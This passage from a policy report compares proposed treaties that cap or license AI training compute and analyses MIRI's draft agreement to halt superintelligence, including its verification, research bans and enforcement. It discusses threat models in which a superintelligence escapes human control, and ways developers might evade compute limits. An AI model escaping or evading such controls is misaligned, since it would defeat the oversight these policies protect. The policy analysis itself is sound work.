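Mulgan and colleagues wanted their observatory to leave it to governments to decide what should be done. The UN took the same view of its panel, whose role UN News (2026) describes as "scientific rather than regulatory". One argument for this is that governments that disagree about regulation may still accept a common account of the facts, and companies may share more with a body that cannot restrict them. If a finding could halt a product, every finding would also attract lobbying. Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind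 executive, would be in a difficult position if her vote could stop a competitor's model.

Other proposals would have governments act on the evidence. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, proposed by the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, would sort AI into tiers of risk. States would license higher-risk systems under common safety standards, allow very high-risk ones only in a joint international laboratory, and prohibit extreme-risk ones until developers could make them safe. A council might take the main political decisions. The UN institution that 22 leaders called for in September would also convene states when AI crossed set capability thresholds.

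The evidence dilemma is a reason to have some kind of trigger for urgent meetings. If the panel learned of a dangerous new ability in October 2026, the next Global Dialogue would be seven months away, long enough for the length of tasks AI can complete to double at least once. The panel's co-chairs can also speak to the General Assembly up to twice a year, but the resolution has no procedure that requires governments to meet after an urgent finding.

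Deciding what should count as an urgent finding is hard. In The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, Bengio distinguished what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", and said that experts still disagree about the extrapolations. In the same article, Barral said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". A trigger based on forecasts would bring that disagreement into every decision. As with red lines, a trigger based on observed events would be easier to apply but would often come after the damage.

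A position between the two is workable. Under the EU AI Act, a panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a specific risk. The Office may then investigate, but the experts do not decide on any restriction. The UN could adopt a version in which an alert from its panel obliges governments to meet within, say, two weeks but leaves the response to them. States would probably accept this more readily than automatic limits, and it would keep the scientists out of the political decision.

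Even a modest trigger depends on what the panel can find out. The EU's experts can prompt action by an office that has legal powers to obtain documents and test a model, but the UN panel has no such office. If the UN adopted capability thresholds today, it would usually learn of a crossing from the developer's announcement or from a national institute that the developer had allowed to test the model.

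## Treaties that cap or license training compute

Most proposed treaties on frontier AI limit training compute rather than capabilities, largely because officials can estimate how much compute a run will use before there is a model to test. Some forbid every run above the limit, others require a licence for such runs, and a few leave the decision to an institution that governments would have to create or strengthen.

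### Five designs

A fixed cap is the simplest design. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a complete draft of such a treaty. Each party would prohibit the development, possession and use of civilian and military AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of $10^{24}$ FLOP. Above a lower "Danger Threshold" of $10^{21}$ FLOP, developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits. Scholefield and colleagues list the treaty at $10^{21}$ FLOP, which is the level where regulation begins rather than the cap.

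The draft would enter into force 60 days after two countries ratify it, even if neither has a frontier AI developer. It counts only 32-bit operations as FLOP, but developers mostly train large models with 16-bit or 8-bit operations, so a company could claim that most of its computing doesn't count. The draft also makes no exception for existing models, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw GPT-4, which was released about eight months before the draft.

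Two other plans set the ban at a much higher compute threshold and require a licence for a wide range of runs below it: *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and several colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023, revised 2025). *Keep the Future Human* would require developers of the most capable systems to guarantee safety and controllability before building them, with lighter rules for weaker or more specialised systems. A licence lets a regulator refuse one project without outlawing every project of the same size. But the regulator has to judge each application, and companies will lobby over each one.

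*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that works mainly through the chips. Each chip would be licensed to perform a certain number of operations, then stop until an authority renewed the licence. To pause frontier AI, the authority would refuse renewals for large runs. Governments would also limit how many chips factories make and who can buy them. A version that needs only a software update to existing chips could be ready within a year, according to an estimate the paper cites, but a well-funded operator might be able to tamper with it. Tamper-proof hardware would take several years of research. Even then, a developer could split a large run into smaller ones that each stay under the limit, unless someone added up the compute they used.

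The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, would have AI safety institutes set and revise the compute threshold instead of fixing a number in the treaty. Crossing the threshold would lead to an examination, not a ban. The institutes would test a model at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings, while accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, states would have to make the developer pause.

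The proposal is unclear about what happens when tests are inconclusive. It says that the institutes should be convinced that a model's risk is acceptable, but also that a pause follows if they determine that it is not. Read strictly, the first statement would stop a training run after inconclusive tests, while the second would let it continue. Such results may be common, because Britain's institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. The review by Scholefield and colleagues describes a related disagreement about who bears the burden of proof. Miotti wants developers to prove safety, while Righetti, a researcher, assumes that regulators will have to prove danger. Righetti recommends tests that would persuade politicians, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help.

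In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) concentrates on how a compute cap would end. He examined arms control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement and found none that listed criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most say only how a state can leave. He recommends a five-year cap, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the cap for two more years or let it end.

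Suitable conditions are hard to write. One condition Finke considers is that a capable model produces no harmful output when paid testers attack it. In one such trial, testers spent 3,000 hours on a system and none defeated it on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people defeated it on all ten within five days.

Under Finke's plan, a state that rejected both the conditions and the extension could end the cap by waiting. Miotti's cap would stay in place until an agency had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. Finke argues that states are more likely to join an agreement they can leave, and more likely to violate one they can't. He would let a party withdraw after extraordinary events, mainly in case a country outside the agreement gets a realistic chance to develop frontier AI. The notice period would be four months,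 which is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. He also suggests letting a subset of the parties approve the conditions, so that no single state could veto them.

### The thresholds and the models they would have stopped

The figures below for *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan come from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares the thresholds in several proposals. The other figures come from the proposals themselves. The last column uses Epoch AI's estimates of about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for GPT-4 and $5 \times 10^{26}$ for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025.

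| Proposal | Oversight or licence above | Ban above | Limit on computing speed | GPT-4 and Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty | $10^{21}$ FLOP | $10^{24}$ FLOP | None | Both banned |
| *A Narrow Path* | $10^{25}$ FLOP | $10^{27}$ FLOP | Licence above $10^{17}$ FLOP/s, ban above $10^{19}$ | Both need a licence |
| Aguirre | $10^{25}$ FLOP | $10^{27}$ FLOP | Licence above $10^{18}$ FLOP/s, ban above $10^{20}$ | Both need a licence |
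| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None set | $10^{25}$ FLOP, as an example | $10^{20}$ FLOP/s, as an example | Both banned at the example figure |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Safety institutes decide | None; a pause follows a finding of unacceptable risk | None | Depends on the threshold and the tests |
| Finke | None set | None set | None | Depends on the number |

Al Ramiah and colleagues mention $10^{25}$ FLOP only as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as that paper's strict cap, and since Koopmanschap worked on both papers, Al Ramiah's team probably had a similar figure in mind. The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, starts its ban at $10^{24}$ FLOP, as Miotti's does.

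A ban on training above $10^{24}$ FLOP would have reversed several years of development, since GPT-4 used 20 times that much compute and Grok 4 used 500 times. A ban above $10^{27}$ FLOP would have allowed both models. Grok 4 used half that amount, so the higher limit would mainly affect models larger than those of 2025.

The limits on speed could matter before the limits on total compute. At the H100's peak of about $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second, only about 5,000 chips would reach $10^{19}$ FLOP/s. A cluster of that size would need $10^{8}$ seconds, or more than three years, to reach the $10^{27}$ FLOP at which *A Narrow Path* bans training. Training Grok 4 on it would have taken about 19 months, even at full speed. If the speed limit applies to training clusters, *A Narrow Path* would have made Grok 4 impractical, although its total compute was within the range that a regulator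 could license. Aguirre's limit allows ten times the speed, which would have cut the same run to about two months.

### Why a fixed number weakens

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less compute. Let $C_0$ be the compute that a given capability requires now, $C_1$ the amount it will require later, and $g$ the factor by which algorithms become more efficient each year. The time between the two is

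$$t = \frac{\ln(C_0 / C_1)}{\ln g}$$

years. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a capability that takes $10^{25}$ FLOP now will take $10^{24}$ in about 2.1 years. At six times a year, it will take about 1.3 years. A model like GPT-4 would fit under Miotti's cap after 2.7 years at the slower rate and 1.7 at the faster one.

The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 gives some idea of the actual rate. According to its developer's technical report, it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, and uses 37 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, to process each one. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token puts its training compute at about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, a sixth of GPT-4's total. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and was at least as good on most common tests, which implies that efficiency improved a little less than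 threefold each year. One pair of models can't establish a trend, but it shows that a developer could match GPT-4 while staying well below a $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold.

A treaty therefore has to lower its compute cap regularly to keep the same capabilities out of reach. Miotti's draft has the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. Between annual meetings, the capability available under it would grow as if the cap had tripled, or risen sixfold at the faster rate. Heim and Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, think revisions might be necessary every couple of months, which would reduce the growth between revisions to 20 to 35 percent. Parliaments cannot ratify six amendments a year, so someone needs the power to change the cap without ratification. Miotti would eventually give that power to an international agency, while Scholefield and colleagues would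 give it to the safety institutes. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest an expert panel, and note that the European Commission can already revise the threshold in the EU's AI Act without a full vote in Parliament.

The panel would also need a method for adjusting the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest giving models a broad set of tests and lowering the threshold whenever one reaches a given score with less compute than before. This uses evidence instead of forecasts, but it detects an improvement only after someone has trained a model with it. The researchers also want a substantial safety margin because such tests are still imprecise. A larger margin means a lower cap, which more developers would object to.

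The problem is especially serious for Finke's five-year term, over which efficiency would improve 243 times at the slower rate and nearly 7,800 times at the faster one. Even at the slower rate, a fixed cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP would by the end of the term allow models that take $2.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train today, almost half of Grok 4's total. Finke acknowledges that AI would keep improving under the cap, but he discusses conditions only for raising it. A five-year agreement would also need a procedure for lowering it.

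These calculations assume that a cap would not change the pace of algorithmic research. The cap might slow it, because researchers often need large experiments to learn whether a new method works at scale, and the largest would be forbidden. Koopmanschap and Barten leave for future work how much restrictions on research could slow the decline. Repeatedly lowering the cap also makes it harder to enforce. At full speed, 100 H100s could perform $10^{24}$ operations in about 58 days, and they would fit inside a shipping container.

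### Compute after pre-training

A limit on pre-training alone would miss much of what makes recent models capable. After pre-training, developers improve a model, for example by rewarding it for solving problems correctly. They can also use more compute when the model runs, by letting it work on a question for longer or by running many copies and keeping the best answer. Miotti's thresholds apply to the compute needed to develop a system, which presumably includes later training but not running the model.

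Even counting later training is complicated when several companies are involved. Suppose one company trains a model with $9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and sells it to another, which adds $2 \times 10^{23}$. The finished model has been trained with $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, although neither company has performed $10^{24}$ operations. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that secure chips could issue a digital receipt for each stage of training, so that an inspector can add up every operation since the model's weights were randomly initialised. If a developer distils a large model into a smaller one, however, the smaller model's receipts might not include the compute used to train the large one. *A Narrow Path* proposes requiring a new licence whenever a modification increases a model's capabilities, which could avoid some of this counting, but regulators would have to decide what qualifies as an increase.

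Limiting compute at run time requires a cap on speed. Aguirre wants to cap operation as well as training, partly so that AI systems cannot work too much faster than people can follow. By a rough calculation, a cap of $10^{20}$ FLOP/s would be loose. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token needs about $2 \times 10^{12}$ operations to produce one, so a cluster at the limit could in theory produce 50 million tokens a second, enough for a million copies that each write 50 tokens a second. Chips run well below their peak at this work, so the actual number of copies would be much lower, but it could still be a very large workforce of agents. A much stricter cap would also affect ordinary services, since a popular chatbot needs a lot of compute too.

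### Compute as a proxy for danger

Critics object that compute is a poor measure of danger. Scholefield and colleagues cite AI researcher Sara Hooker's point that the relationship between compute and capability is an observed pattern, not a scientific law. A small model trained on data about viruses could be more dangerous than a much larger one that forecasts the weather.

The objection is much stronger against Miotti's cap than against a threshold that only selects models for examination. If a ban catches a harmless model, society loses the model's benefits, whereas under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty the developer faces an audit and some delay. Missing a dangerous small model is equally serious under both designs, and no threshold at these levels would prevent it. Governments would need separate rules for such models, perhaps based on the data that developers use.

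Supporters reply that the alternatives are worse as a first test. According to the review by Scholefield and colleagues, a model's architecture is hard to express as a number, training data quality has no standard measure, and developers cannot reliably predict capabilities before training. Parameter count is easy to define but harder to monitor than compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous capabilities can only detect dangers someone has thought of, whereas a compute limit also keeps out models with unanticipated dangers.

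Some plans combine compute with other criteria. Miotti's treaty also bans human-level AI regardless of the compute used, but defines it as human-level performance at "a wide variety of intellectual tasks", which governments could dispute for years. Aguirre would make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. Finke thinks governments could eventually ban specific capabilities, such as an AI's ability to copy itself without human help, and would then not need to relax the compute limit later. He still prefers a compute limit for now, because no one has defined capability levels precisely enough to stop developers from getting around them. The most defensible arrangement is probably to select training runs for examination by their compute, then use capability tests to decide which to stop.

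### An exemption for an international laboratory

If governments ban training above a threshold, they must decide whether anyone may continue. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) would exempt one institution, a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) Researchers from all the signatory countries would study advanced AI there, in closed facilities with an isolated network. Miotti's draft treaty would have a future agency research highly powerful systems, but it contains no explicit exemption of this kind, so negotiators would have to add one.

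The *Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation*, a blueprint by Tolga Bilge, would also set up a joint laboratory. According to Scholefield and colleagues, only that laboratory could train models above $10^{23}$ FLOP, and nobody could exceed $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Under that cap, the laboratory could have trained GPT-4 but not Grok 4.

The main argument for a laboratory is that it would end the race between developers, because a single project could slow down without being overtaken. Finke thinks it could also be more democratic than development by private companies. In Miotti's plan, the laboratory would produce the evidence governments need before they lift the ban. He could argue that without it, governments would have no safe way to learn whether larger models can be controlled, and the ban might last indefinitely.

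Scholefield and colleagues would exempt no one from the compute limit. An international laboratory could still make a catastrophic mistake, and its international status would not make its models safer. Finke warns that such a laboratory could become powerful compared with any one of the states that created it. Setting it up would also require perhaps unprecedented cooperation, and a state whose membership was essential could use that leverage to keep the restrictions in place. MAGIC would also set the threshold above which only it could develop models, which would give it an interest in keeping the threshold low and in judging its own work leniently.

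Governments could reduce these risks by letting a separate body set thresholds and requiring its approval for each of the laboratory's large runs. Bilge's upper limit would also help. Opponents could add that researchers can learn a good deal from models below the cap, for instance by trying to explain all of a model's outputs from its internal workings, another of the conditions Finke considers. The results might not hold for much larger models.

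The Conditional AI Safety Treaty mostly avoids this dispute because it does not reserve large models for anyone. A company could train above the threshold unless the safety institutes found the risk unacceptable, and governments could build a joint laboratory under the same rules.

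## The MIRI draft agreement to halt superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, wants to stop general-purpose AI from becoming more capable, and its staff have drafted the agreement they think this would require. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with notes on each. It came out in November 2025 and appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. The draft caps training compute at the same level as Miotti's, restricts research, moves most AI chips into monitored facilities and lists what members may do to countries that refuse to join.

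MIRI proposes a halt because it expects a superintelligence built with present methods to escape human control and probably cause human extinction. Nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce one, so the agreement would stop development well short of the danger. MIRI argues that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. In a 2023 survey it cites, 38 percent of respondents at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more, assuming that AI comes to outperform people at every task.

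### Purpose and debt to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Article I forbids each party to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to let anyone under its jurisdiction do so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that, so the article also presumes that any unauthorised development beyond the agreement's numerical limits is aimed at superintelligence. In practice, inspectors would enforce those limits.

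The MIRI draft is modeled mainly on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections, and in return they may use nuclear power. The draft follows the NPT's preamble closely and offers a similar bargain. Countries that join may own, make and use AI chips under supervision, and countries that stay out lose access to them.

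The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets five states keep the nuclear weapons they already had, whereas the MIRI draft allows nobody a superintelligence, including the United States and China. The NPT survived even though India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining it and North Korea did so after leaving, but a single superintelligence anywhere would defeat the MIRI agreement's purpose. Parties must therefore assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent its development in other countries.

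In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version, Scher (2025) pointed out other weaknesses in the comparison. Governments own nuclear weapons, while companies develop most AI, and far more money is at stake than in most earlier treaties. He put the market for the refrigerants and other chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol at about $10 billion, against a stock market value of $4 trillion for Nvidia alone. Comparing a market with a share valuation is rough, but the gap is enormous.

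A halt to superintelligence could be easier to agree on than nuclear arms control, because nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over rivals, while a misaligned superintelligence would kill the people who built it too. But this danger will only restrain governments that believe in it. A leader who thinks his country's engineers can control the system will expect it to bring a greater advantage than nuclear weapons.

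### Washington and Beijing in charge

Under Article III, an Executive Council governs the agreement. Its initial members are the United States and China, which also fund it, and other powerful states may negotiate to join. A Coalition Technical Body coordinates inspections, tracks chips and proposes changes to the limits. Its director-general can change a compute threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. This process is much faster than the annual review in Miotti's draft.

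The Council acts by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. The United States and China could therefore each block a challenge inspection of a site on their own territory. Neither country could be found in violation without its own agreement, although they are the two most likely to build a superintelligence and the Council can rule against any other country. Scher and colleagues rely instead on the two countries' intelligence services, which would receive everything the technical body learns, unfiltered. As rivals, the two countries would probably accept few other arrangements.

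Taiwan needs special treatment because TSMC makes most advanced AI chips there and China claims the island. The notes suggest copying the arrangement already used for nuclear inspections in Taiwan. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

### Training limits and the 16-chip cluster

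| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training up to $10^{22}$ FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Post-training above $10^{23}$ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Owning a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

Before a monitored run, the developer must give the technical body the code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the compute the run will use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The technical body can later pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour. It can also authorise exceptions, even above $10^{24}$ FLOP, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

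The separate limit on post-training covers existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than $10^{24}$ FLOP, and developers had released the weights of many of them. Since nobody can recall those copies, the draft lets people keep using them but limits further training. It also counts low-precision operations in full, so developers could not avoid the cap by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

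The limit on clusters follows from the limits on training. As an illustration, assume that each H100 performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful FLOP/s, about 40 percent of its peak in 16-bit arithmetic. Sixteen chips then perform $6.4 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s, and the times to reach the two thresholds are

$$t_{22} = \frac{10^{22}}{6.4 \times 10^{15}} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 18\ \text{days}$$

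$$t_{24} = \frac{10^{24}}{6.4 \times 10^{15}} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{8}\ \text{seconds} \approx 5\ \text{years}$$

On the same assumption, 100 chips would reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in about nine and a half months, and 1,000 chips in 29 days. Even a 100-chip limit would therefore let someone train a prohibited model within a year outside any monitored facility.

Scher and colleagues assume a faster rate, with 8-bit arithmetic at half the chip's peak speed. They calculate that 16 chips would take 7.3 days to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP and two years to reach $10^{24}$. They call the longer run "somewhat impractical", which is less true for a government willing to wait than for a company. They accept that the limit might have to fall to eight chips, as in the version Scher presented in August 2025.

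Some critics think the 16-chip limit is needlessly low. At the rate in the illustration, 16 chips would need nearly 2,500 years to perform the $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations that went into Grok 4. But the cluster limit protects a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP, so anyone who wants a higher limit has to argue for a higher cap. The limit would affect few private individuals, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. However, MIRI's *Summary* describes it as roughly the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory, so many academic departments would have to move their chips.

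A developer might try to get around the limit by linking several small clusters. Under Article II, chips count as one cluster if they share a building, have a fast enough connection or work together on a task. The limit also applies to the chips' combined memory, which makes it harder to split a run between sites.

Under Article V, each party has 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, put it in a declared facility and submit a register. It must then update the register at least every 90 days. Large data centres can stay where they are. The owners of smaller clusters would keep their chips but might have to move them to a shared facility and use them remotely. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips count as working until the technical body certifies their destruction.

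The timetable is inconsistent. According to an appendix to the paper, authorities should be monitoring all clusters above 100 H100-equivalents by day 100, but they have two years to reach those between 16 and 100. Most parties would therefore break the 120-day rule without intending to. A later deadline for small clusters would be more realistic, though it would also give cheats more time to hide chips.

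Article VI extends the monitoring to chip factories, which must stop making AI chips if inspectors cannot track their output. Under Article VII, inspectors check what the chips in declared facilities are doing. If they cannot rule out prohibited training, the operator must switch the chips off.

### Why the draft restricts research

A cap on compute leaves developers free to find better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite a study estimating that algorithms improve threefold each year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to a single chip after about two and a half years ($\ln 16 / \ln 3 \approx 2.5$). Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers, which the team considers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

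Progress can also come in jumps. The same research estimates that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut compute requirements by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Approaches other than deep learning might need so little hardware that chip controls would not matter.

Article VIII restricts work that would significantly advance general-purpose AI towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute it needs. It also covers methods for training across scattered sites, advances in AI chip manufacturing, and faster or more efficient chip designs. A research division of the technical body would sort this work into controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, and prohibited research, which nobody could fund, teach, publish or supervise. Work on AI for specific applications, such as diagnosing disease or modelling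 the climate, would remain legal.

The words "significantly" and "dramatically" are a problem because much of the threefold yearly improvement could come from many small changes, none of them dramatic. If the research division reads the article literally, that progress will continue, but a broad reading will restrict much of ordinary machine learning.

Article IX explains how to police the research ban. Each country would assign an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations and secure accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor their employment and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Inspectors could also find evidence in the monitored training runs, which may use only methods on an approved list. An unfamiliar method in a developer's code would suggest that somebody had done forbidden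 research.

Whether agencies can verify the research ban depends on how many people they have to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of whom are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions know the basics. Agencies could plausibly keep track of the first few thousand, but a handful of people testing a new approach on ordinary computers might never attract attention. In his talk, Scher called verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points. It would become harder if AI systems did most of the research, because inspectors would have to check what existing models were working on.

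The agreement would greatly hinder science. A doctoral student who found a way to train language models on a tenth of the data would have to report the discovery to a secure government office instead of publishing it. A better training method for a protein model may also work for a general one, so researchers in permitted fields would often need a ruling before they began, and the research division could later change that ruling. The ban on more efficient chips would also prevent electricity savings.

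Researchers would lose privacy too. The draft lets a scientist's home state observe interviews "to ensure no misconduct", but for a Chinese émigré in California, the Chinese officials in the room might be the main danger. The draft does protect whistleblowers and offers asylum to those who need it.

American courts might strike down a default ban on research, which Scher acknowledges could violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it. The government tried to use that rule against the magazine *The Progressive* in 1979, but dropped the case before a higher court could settle whether the rule was constitutional.

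### Countries that stay out or leave

The agreement would first use trade to put pressure on non-parties. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines used to make those chips. Members would need authorisation to sell non-parties other chips made on a 28-nanometre or more advanced process, including processors for phones and ordinary computers. Non-parties could still rent monitored AI chips over the internet, though according to the notes, members could end this as well.

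If a country appears to be building superintelligence anyway, Article XII permits "Protective Actions". Except in an emergency, members should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They may then sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centres. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the state taking it must publicly explain its purpose and what would end it. Other parties promise not to retaliate. Abecassis has presented the agreement as a defensive military coalition of former rivals, and Article XII is the part that best fits that description.

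The promise not to retaliate would bind only members. The draft bases its legal case on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept force against an imminent attack, but a large training run is very different from one. The precedents in the notes, including the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025, show that states sometimes act this way, but they don't make it lawful. Two months after the June strikes, Scher said their effect was still unknown.

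The safeguards are also weak against powerful members. A single state can decide that the evidence is credible and attack before the Council reviews the action. Since the Council needs consensus, the United States or China could block any finding against itself. Either country would risk nuclear war by attacking the other's data centres, so in practice Article XII threatens smaller countries more than these two.

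The MIRI draft lets a country withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording the NPT also uses. It requires twelve months' notice, compared with three under the NPT. During that year, the departing state must destroy its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or transfer them to Council-approved control. The state remains open to attack after it withdraws. These terms address the danger of a party starting a forbidden training run on the day its notice expires, but a government that wants to build superintelligence would be unlikely to surrender its chips first. North Korea left the NPT and kept its nuclear programme despite sanctions. The draft's notes therefore mention stronger options, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters.

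### The web draft and the paper

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. That draft has the same compute limits and nearly the same articles on force and withdrawal, but divides power very differently.

| | Web draft | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 seats: the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
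| Council decisions, including challenge inspections | Usually by majority | By consensus |
| Monitored training runs | A new agency reviews them; 30 days' silence counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Information about those runs | The agency keeps it confidential unless it finds a violation | The technical body shares it with the United States and China |
| Restricted research | Any gain in the capability or efficiency of frontier methods, and all AI research beyond machine learning | Significant steps towards superintelligence or dramatic cuts in compute |
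| Monitoring of researchers | Employment and whereabouts | Employment |
| Amendments | Any party can block them | The Council decides |

Under the web draft, eight of the fifteen council members could order an inspection in the United States or China, and neither country could veto it. This would give smaller countries real influence, but it also makes the US Senate and the Chinese leadership seem very unlikely to accept the draft. The paper's version is more realistic for those two governments but much less attractive to other countries, which by joining would agree in advance to any amendments the United States and China adopted.

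The web draft's research ban is broader and more intrusive, but it would catch small improvements that the paper's wording might miss. The paper adds the list of approved training methods, the memory limit, a power for the Council to cap annual chip production, and a gradual path to the agreement. *If Anyone Builds It* recommends against starting with smaller steps, arguing that the situation is already out of hand.

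### Conceded drawbacks and outside criticism

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would forgo benefits from more capable AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. On that estimate, the United States would lose little by giving up its lead, though Trump claimed in September 2026 that the lead was at least a year. The United States would also put far more chips under monitoring than any other country, because its companies own most of them.

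Inspections could leak secrets, even though the draft bars inspectors from removing data from a training site and requires the technical body to control access to it. Chinese and American officials would still read the code for every monitored run in each other's countries, and they could remember an algorithm without copying a file. The list of approved methods would limit the damage, because monitored runs could not use new techniques.

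A government could misuse a register of chips and researchers to control its critics. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, since a company that built an aligned superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. To limit abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral oversight. Their reply holds only if somebody could control a superintelligence, which they think unlikely with current methods, but the risk of abuse under the agreement would begin as soon as governments set up the register.

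Some AI safety researchers share the team's fears but oppose a long halt. They want to keep developing AI slowly and use the most capable models that people can still control to help solve alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. A ban on AI research would also slow alignment work. They also doubt that an agreement would last for decades, because governments change and any large member could pull out. Some report that such agreements often collapse in war games.

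Scher and colleagues answer that early human-level systems may be neither trustworthy nor able to solve the problem, and that more capable systems would be more dangerous to use. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. The draft could accommodate part of the criticism, since the technical body can authorise larger runs for safety evaluations. It has no such exception for alignment research in general, and adding one would create an obvious way to disguise forbidden work.

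The halt has no fixed end. The paper suggests conditions for lifting it, including an alignment field with years of proven success and strong controls on misuse, but the agreement's articles do not include these conditions. Both members of the Council would have to agree to relax the limits, so either could prolong the halt indefinitely.

### Political will and the staged path

Scher and colleagues say that governments do not yet have the will to adopt the agreement. MIRI replies that the will to adopt many policies is missing until it suddenly appears, and that a crisis, a popular movement or better-informed leaders could create it here. Delay is also risky, because chips spread, governments have time to build secret data centres, and models become dangerous to run as well as to train. In August 2025 the team judged that existing models could not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence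 much. Governments would have to make that judgement again for the models of late 2026.

Appendix C of the paper describes a gradual route, which the team presents as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation:

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or elections. Both countries start tracking chips.
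2. They open secure channels between senior AI and cybersecurity officials, exchange confidential reports each year on their most consequential systems, and give notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits on training and research, and test ways to verify them.
4. They bring the full agreement into force with other countries.
5. Governments use the time to work on alignment, misuse, unemployment and the concentration of power.
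6. They develop superintelligence under international safeguards.

By early December 2026, the two countries had agreed to set up an incident channel, which resembles part of the second stage. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI comes closest to the opening declaration, but it contains no promise about cyberattacks. Neither of the texts published in September provides for notice of training runs, although such notice would require no inspectors and would not limit what either country could build.

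## Checking what declared data centres are doing

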